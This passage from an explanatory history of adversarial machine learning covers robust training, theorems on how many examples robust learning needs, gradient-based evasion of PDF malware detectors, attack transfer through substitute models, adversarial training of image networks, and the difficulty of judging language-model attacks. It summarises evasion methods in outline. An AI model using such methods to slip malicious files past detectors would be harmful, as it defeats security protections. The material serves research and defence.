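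They also described an online version. For each example in turn, it finds the worst transformation under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the transformed example. Adversarial training follows the same loop, except that the online version also caps the size of the weights.

Teo and colleagues tested the batch method on MNIST with 10 to 50 training images per digit and 20 transformations, including shifts of one or two pixels and rotations of 10 degrees. The batch method and an SVM trained on all the transformed copies at once both clearly outperformed an ordinary SVM, but the batch method needed only about half as many support vectors (the training points that define the boundary) as the SVM trained on the copies. The gain was in ordinary accuracy, because the test used the standard MNIST digits.

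For spam, they let the opponent scale the counts of up to K words instead of only deleting them. Suppose the opponent can halve one count or multiply it by eight. If four words contribute 2.0, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3 to the score, halving the first count lowers the score by 1.0, but multiplying the last by eight lowers it by 2.1. The opponent therefore does best by repeating a word that already points to the wrong class. Scaling a count of zero leaves it at zero, so this opponent can't introduce new words either.

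The training set had 4,000 messages and about 207,000 features, far too many for the original quadratic program. On 7,500 test messages, training with an ordinary hinge loss gave 74.75 per cent accuracy. Guarding against deleting 14 words raised accuracy to 81.73 per cent, and guarding against scaling ten words raised it to 83.71 per cent. Teo and colleagues did not alter the test messages, so robust training evidently helped with ordinary differences between the training and test mail.

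In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) replaced the SVM's ℓ2 penalty, which Globerson and Roweis had kept, with a cap on the size of every weight, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 penalty still allows one large weight beside many small ones. The cap fits the pattern of dual norms for the SVM, where the largest weight determined how much harm an opponent could do by concentrating a change on a few features. Dekel and Shamir also gave each feature a value and limited the total value the opponent could delete.

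They solved the problem with a linear program and with a faster method, a variant of an early online learning rule called the perceptron. When the worst deletion leaves too small a margin, this variant adjusts the weights of the surviving features and cuts back any weight that exceeds the cap. The final classifier uses each feature's average weight over all the training steps.

One of Dekel and Shamir's tests shows how heavily an ordinary SVM can depend on a few features. They made 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20 per cent of the labels and then added two more features, each an exact copy of the resulting label. With one copy deleted from the test inputs, both the SVM and the linear program made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error was 47.7 per cent, close to guessing, while the linear program's was 22 per cent, near the best possible. However, Dekel and Shamir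 had given the linear program information that the SVM did not have, by specifying that the two copies were ten times as valuable as the other features.

They then repeated the random-deletion tests on the public spam data and on 4s and 7s, and did substantially better than Globerson and Roweis. In a harder test, an opponent deleted the most valuable features of each test input, which was the kind of deletion the classifiers had been trained to withstand. Both of their methods outperformed the SVM in this test too.

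### How many examples robustness takes

Low worst-case loss on the training data is useful only if it carries over to new inputs. Dekel and Shamir proved a generalization bound for their linear classifiers, and learning theorists later studied the same problem for arbitrary classes of classifiers. In the theorists' model, unlike in malicious noise, the training examples are clean and the opponent can alter every test input, but only in limited ways. A classifier's robust error is the probability that it misclassifies at least one allowed version of a new input.

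In *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) gave each input at most m allowed versions and reduced robust learning to ordinary learning. Their algorithm gives every version of every training input a weight. In each round, an ordinary learner finds the rule with the lowest weighted error, and the algorithm raises the weights of the versions that rule gets wrong. The algorithm outputs a random mixture of these rules, whose worst-case error on the training set is nearly the lowest that any mixture can achieve. For a class of N rules, about ln(N/δ)/ε⁴ examples are enough for the robust error on new inputs to be within ε of the robust error on the training set, with probability 1 − δ. For a million rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 170,000 examples.

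*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) replaced ε⁴ with ε² and allowed infinite classes with finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. But its bound also grows with k ln k, where k is the number of allowed versions. Deleting at most one of 57 features gives up to 58 versions, which is manageable, whereas deleting up to ten gives more than 50 billion.

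A small VC dimension makes ordinary learning easy. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that any class with finite VC dimension can also be learned robustly, but sometimes only by an improper learner, which may output a rule outside the class, such as a majority vote of several rules. They constructed a class with VC dimension 1 that no proper learner, which must choose a rule from the class, can learn robustly, even with unlimited data.

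The construction starts with 3m inputs whose sets of allowed versions don't overlap. Each rule has a weak spot near exactly m of the inputs, meaning one altered version that it labels negative, and it labels everything else positive. No two rules share a weak spot. The true labels are all positive, and the data come from 2m of the inputs, near which one rule has no weak spots. A learner's m examples cover at most half of these inputs. All the rules give the examples themselves the same labels, and the examples don't reveal which of the other inputs lie outside the data. However the learner picks a rule, its robust error will average at least 25 per cent for some choice of the 2m inputs. Combining such classes for every m produces a class on which proper learners fail with any amount of data.

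A majority vote among three different rules solves this example. No two rules share a weak spot, so an altered input fools at most one of the three, and the other two outvote it. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can succeed for every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation set, even an infinite one. Their bound on the number of examples grew roughly as d times d\*, where d\* is the dual VC dimension, a measure of how many ways inputs can divide up the rules. For linear classifiers d\* is proportional to d, but for some classes it is as large as 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10.

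*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) removed that extra factor. Its method draws many random samples from the training data, finds a rule with the lowest robust error on each, and takes a majority vote of these rules. If some rule in the class has no robust error, the number of examples needed is proportional to d/ε, plus a term for the confidence level, as in ordinary learning. The dual dimension now affects only the computation. The method fits on the order of d\* rules, whereas a vote of three is enough in ordinary learning. For some classes, a learner that can use the class only through such fits needs at least d\* of them, however many examples it has.

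A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same bound with a different vote and also proved the best possible rate, d/ε², for the case where no rule in the class is perfect. For the perfect case, their method trains a rule on every subset of the training data and takes the majority. The proof counts the training examples that the vote would get wrong if it had not seen them:

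1. For each such example, fix an altered version that fools the vote. At least half of the rules trained without the example misclassify this version, while every rule trained with the example gets it right.
2. A rule's mistakes on these versions therefore reveal which examples were missing from its subset. A rule with r mistakes must have missed r particular examples, and only one subset in 2ʳ does.
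3. If there were q such examples, at least a sixteenth of all subsets would produce rules with q/5 or more mistakes. But a class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of different patterns of mistakes, too few to account for so many subsets once q exceeds 60d.

With d = 10, the vote would therefore get at most 600 left-out examples wrong, however large the training set. With 60,000 training examples, that is 1 per cent.

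These theorems concern the worst distribution of inputs. On a particular distribution, robust learning can still need more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and others about two normally distributed classes in n dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning needs at least on the order of √n/ln n. This result is compatible with the theorems because the VC dimension of linear classifiers grows with n, so the general bound allows for more examples than Schmidt's result requires.

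Matching the best rule in a class is also of little use if no rule in the class is robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They proved that, for any classifier with an error of 1 per cent, an opponent who can flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error to 50 per cent. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. Photographs and e-mails are far from random, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

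In 2025, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner studied an easier task, in which the learner is compared with rules that must withstand slightly larger perturbations than the learner faces. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, simple learners that are almost proper then need a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but fully proper learning can still be impossible.

The 2026 theorems on votes assume that a learner can find the rule with the lowest robust error on its sample. For neural networks, adversarial training only approximates this, and it often overfits, with robust error rising on new inputs while it keeps falling on the training data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote among adversarially trained networks might reduce this overfitting, but they have not tested it.

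## What research since 2013 inherited, rediscovered and added

Adversarial training reached neural networks through four papers published between 2013 and 2017. The first came from security researchers who knew the work on spam filters and deleted features. The other three came from deep learning researchers, who cited almost none of the work described in the preceding sections, although they used some of the same mathematics.

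### Following the gradient past a malware detector

In early 2013, it looked as if nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and then tried to fool it. Their most aggressive attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time against a linear SVM but got only 0.025 per cent of malicious files past an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, according to *Wild Patterns*, a keynote lecture on the field's history (Biggio, 2025). They suspected that the kernel's transformation was too hard to invert.

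Later that year they joined a team that showed otherwise. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) computed the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. They then changed the input in small steps that lowered the score, bringing it back within the permitted change whenever a step went too far. This method works on any classifier whose score has a usable gradient.

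They tested it on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented by counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. When the detectors were set to flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear SVM almost every time. The Gaussian SVM withstood somewhat more additions but also failed.

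Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack almost no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless files made the attack succeed far more often. Defensive distillation later created the same false impression of safety.

Biggio and colleagues also showed that an attacker could evade the detector without having a copy of it. They trained a substitute of the same type on only 100 files, labelled by the real detector. Disguises computed on the substitute fooled the real detector almost as often as those computed on the detector itself.

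### Changes too small to see

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but they had started with a different aim, to understand what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli's survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), Szegedy and colleagues expected to see altered backgrounds or objects, but the changes were almost invisible.

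For AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the typical change per pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 of 255 brightness levels. The search succeeded on every image tried.

They also compared these changes with random noise on two small networks that misread fewer than 2 per cent of new handwritten digits. Calculated changes of about 0.06 per pixel made the networks misread every training digit, while random noise about five times as large made them misread only 4 to 5 per cent.

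More surprisingly, other networks often misclassified the changed images too. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and computed changes to fool a network trained on one half. The table shows how often two other networks misclassified the resulting images.

| Change to the test digits | Different network, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, average size 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
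| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Calculated, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

To investigate how small changes to an input could greatly change a network's output, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change. The bounds for its eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. The paper noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that they exist. It suggested penalising the bounds during training, much as Wu and Moody had penalised the product of two layers' weights in 1996.

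They also tried an early form of adversarial training, using a pool of adversarial examples that they refreshed as the network changed. They measured its success by ordinary accuracy. The error on new digits fell below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent with weight decay alone.

### The argument from linearity

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples resemble the rational numbers, which lie close to every point on the number line even though a random draw would almost never hit one. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation a year later. In a linear model with many inputs, as in the earlier example with 784 pixels, tiny changes to the inputs, each in the worst direction, add up to a large change in the score. Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but designers choose units that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train.

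If the argument is right, a single step along the sign of the gradient should fool a deep network. With ε = 0.25, one such step caused a network to misclassify 89.4 per cent of MNIST test digits. The argument would also explain transfer, since models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time.

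Training on one-step examples reduced the error under this attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random changes of the same size to each pixel left it at 86.2 per cent, as expected from the earlier comparison of random and worst-case noise. Combining twelve networks did not help much either. The error was 91.1 per cent when the attack targeted all twelve.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within each of many small regions. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, under which both images should lie in the same region. But a function with many slight bends can still be close to a straight line, so approximate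 linearity could still explain why the one-step attack succeeds.

### Training against a stronger search

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues showed that CIFAR-10 networks given one-step training were still highly vulnerable to attacks that used repeated steps. The table gives the accuracy of networks of two sizes when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels.

| Network | Trained on | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
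|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Unaltered images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Smaller | One-step attacks | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Smaller | Repeated-step attacks | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Larger | Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Larger | One-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Larger | Repeated-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on one-step attacks did better on images altered by those attacks than on unaltered ones, a sign that they had learned to handle the narrow range of images those attacks produce. The stronger attack fooled them every time.

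Repeated steps might miss the worst perturbation too. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches won't find anything much worse, although it can't exclude a rare perturbation that they all miss.

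A theorem by John Danskin explains why training on the perturbed images is a sensible way to lower the worst-case loss. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss over the allowed perturbations, and let δ\* be the perturbation that causes it. If L is smooth and δ\* is unique, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

The training algorithm can therefore hold δ\* fixed while it adjusts the weights. For example, with the linear loss 1 − y w·x, an ℓ∞ limit of ε and no zero weights, the worst-case loss is 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁, and its gradient is −yx + ε sign(w). Holding δ\* = −yε sign(w) fixed gives the gradient −y(x + δ\*), which is the same vector. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because many have activation functions with corners and the search finds δ\* only approximately, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

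Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their networks. Many other defences of the period failed when others attacked them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 that three papers had shown to be weaker than first reported. They also described a simple way to check an attack. An attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less, so if a defence appears to do better against the attacker with more freedom, that attack has probably failed for technical reasons.

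Unreliable attacks remain a problem. Biggio reports that widely used software libraries contained faulty versions of the repeated-step attack, and that a 2025 benchmark tested more than 100 attack implementations to find which ones work.

### What the four papers cited

The reference lists of the four papers show which of the eight earlier lines of work they drew on. In the table, "inherited" means that a paper cited and used the earlier work, and "rediscovered" means that a paper contains mathematics closely related to the earlier work without citing it.

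| Earlier work | Connection with the four papers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training examples | None; all four concern altered test inputs | No link |
| Training on noisy inputs | Goodfellow and colleagues compared random with worst-case changes | Rediscovered |
| Penalties on sensitivity | The one-step attack implies a penalty on the input gradient | Rediscovered |
| Adaptive filter with a guarantee | Szegedy and colleagues also bounded amplification, but for altered inputs | Similar idea, different theorem |
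| Speech recognition in noise | None | No link |
| Margins as robust optimisation | Mądry and colleagues cited a textbook on robust optimisation; Goodfellow and colleagues derived a robust linear classifier | Inherited by the first, rediscovered by the second |
| Spam filtering as a game | Biggio and colleagues cited Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek | Inherited |
| Training against deleted features | Biggio and colleagues cited Globerson and Roweis and followed their digit task; Mądry and colleagues used the same minimax form | Inherited by the first, rediscovered by the second |

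None of the three deep learning papers cites Dalvi and colleagues, Globerson and Roweis, or the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, so the division from the earlier work is clear. But a missing citation doesn't prove that the researchers had never seen that work, and Szegedy and colleagues listed only 13 references in all. Mądry and colleagues drew on general optimisation and decision theory. They cited the textbook by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski, so the modern objective comes directly from the robust optimisation of the 1990s, but not through the robust classifiers developed in between.

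Security researchers kept using the older results. In his lecture, Biggio describes a detector for malicious Android apps based on Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's proof that robustness and regularisation are equivalent. The detector limits the largest weight, as Dekel and Shamir's classifiers did in 2008.

### When did the field begin?

Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper. They date the field to the 2004 spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues. By 2014 the field had a taxonomy of attacks, regular workshops, and methods for poisoning and evasion. In their view, deep learning researchers then rediscovered much of this, including attacks by repeated gradient steps and the use of substitute models.

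Their case is strong for these two techniques, both of which appear in the 2013 paper on PDF detectors. It is weaker for adversarial training, which they call "not very different" from the approach of Dalvi and colleagues. Adversarial training uses attacks on the model being trained, but Dalvi and colleagues designed their filter to counter attacks on its predecessor. Globerson and Roweis came closer to adversarial training.

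The 2013 paper attacked an SVM with a linear kernel on MNIST digits, and the nonlinear classifiers it attacked were PDF detectors. Biggio and Roli mistakenly say that it contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear classifiers, and Biggio's lecture mistakenly describes the digit classifier as an SVM with a Gaussian kernel.

Biggio and Roli grant that the two groups started from different premises, and the deep learning papers found something that the security literature had not. Spam filters fail when a spammer adds twenty words that any reader can see, but few people expected a network that recognises photographs well to fail because of changes that nobody can see. It was already partly known that attacks transfer between models, since the PDF attack worked through a substitute classifier. That substitute, however, was the same type of classifier as the real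 detector and had learned from its answers. Szegedy and colleagues showed that attacks also transfer between networks of different designs and between networks with no training examples in common.

Testing defences with attacks of increasing strength was already an aim of the 2013 security paper. After 2014, this testing happened on a larger scale. Researchers proposed dozens of defences and others tried to break them, so surviving a serious attack became the normal standard of evidence that a defence worked.

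### Do small perturbations matter for security?

Some deep learning researchers have also criticised the focus on invisible changes. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, agree that this research developed without close ties to earlier security work. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which assume that an attacker receives a random input and may make only changes of small norm. They looked for a real system whose attackers would face these restrictions and found no compelling example.

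Attackers often don't need to limit themselves to small changes to an existing input. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A person who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers also want the stream to get past the copyright filter and will tolerate the cropping. Spammers write their messages from scratch. The norm of a change is also a poor guide to whether people will notice it. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values by a large amount.

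By this standard, some of the older work was more realistic. Dalvi and colleagues limited their spammer by cost, not by how strange the message looked. Biggio and colleagues allowed only changes that left a PDF file working. They also assumed that an attacker would use the whole permitted change to get well past the boundary, since a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that had only just crossed it.

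Gilmer and colleagues aimed their criticism at papers that claim to improve security, and accepted that there are other reasons to study small perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not. Machines can beat people at a task and still do no better than random guessing after changes that would hardly affect a person, which suggests that they make decisions very differently.

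### The price in accuracy

Robust networks have usually been less accurate on unaltered images. There was a hint of this in the first experiments, when Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear digit classifiers with increasingly strong weight decay. The average change needed to make them misclassify a digit rose from 0.062 to 0.10 and then 0.14, while their error on new digits rose from 7.4 to 9.4 and then 20 per cent. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, repeated-step training lowered the smaller network's accuracy on unaltered images by 13.3 percentage points and the larger one's by 7.9.

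Adversarial training doesn't always raise error on ordinary inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a large network on one-step attacks, its error on ordinary MNIST images fell from 1.14 to 0.78 per cent, because the training regularised a network that had been overfitting slightly.

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a simple setting in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Another 100 features are almost useless individually, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.2 in the direction of the label. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign matches the label 97.7 per cent of the time. An opponent who can change every feature by 0.4 can reduce that to 2.3 per cent, but cannot reverse the sign of the first feature. A classifier that uses only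 the first feature is therefore 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack, but without the attack it is less accurate than one that also uses the weak features.

Real images may not require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Even the closest pair in the training set differed by about 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, almost seven times the usual limit of 8/255 on adversarial perturbations. A classifier could therefore be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these images. This suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from how networks learn and generalise, and that better methods or more data might reduce it.

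That is roughly what has happened, though slowly. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified about 94 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 74 per cent under AutoAttack at the same limit of 8/255. Seven years earlier, Mądry and colleagues had reached 87 per cent on unaltered images and 46 per cent under a weaker attack. Much of the gain came from larger networks and huge numbers of artificially generated training images.

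The trend fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. They estimated that people would level off at about the same point, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from a flaw in the test. In the 2024 comparison of adversarial training with gradient penalties, the adversarially trained ImageNet network lost about 21 percentage points of accuracy under attack, even at the smaller perturbation limit of 4/255.

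### Language models

Research has moved on to language models, where it is unclear what these percentages even mean. In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that progress has been slow even on small image perturbations, which they call a toy problem. They argue that the newer problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

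The minimax objective requires a perturbation set, a correct answer and a way to search for the highest loss. These requirements are difficult to meet for a language model, which has no single well-defined task. Its users can type anything, so an attacker does not have to stay close to an original input. A request may have many acceptable replies, and judging whether a long reply is harmful is much harder than comparing two labels.

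Searching for attacks on a language model is harder because words can't change by tiny amounts. Biggio and colleagues had already met this problem with keyword counts, where a gradient step can lead to an input that doesn't exist. They chose the valid neighbour that best matched the gradient's direction, but a prompt has far more neighbours than a list of 100 counts. So when an attack on a language model fails, it is hard to tell whether the model is robust or the search was poor.

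Biggio reaches a similar judgement in his lecture. He sees only small progress on the older problems after more than twenty years, and considers the security of language models ill-defined because alignment has no clear definition. He is more hopeful about systems with few input features and tightly constrained attackers, such as a filter that protects websites from malicious database commands. Robust training raised the filter's performance against disguised commands from 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent.
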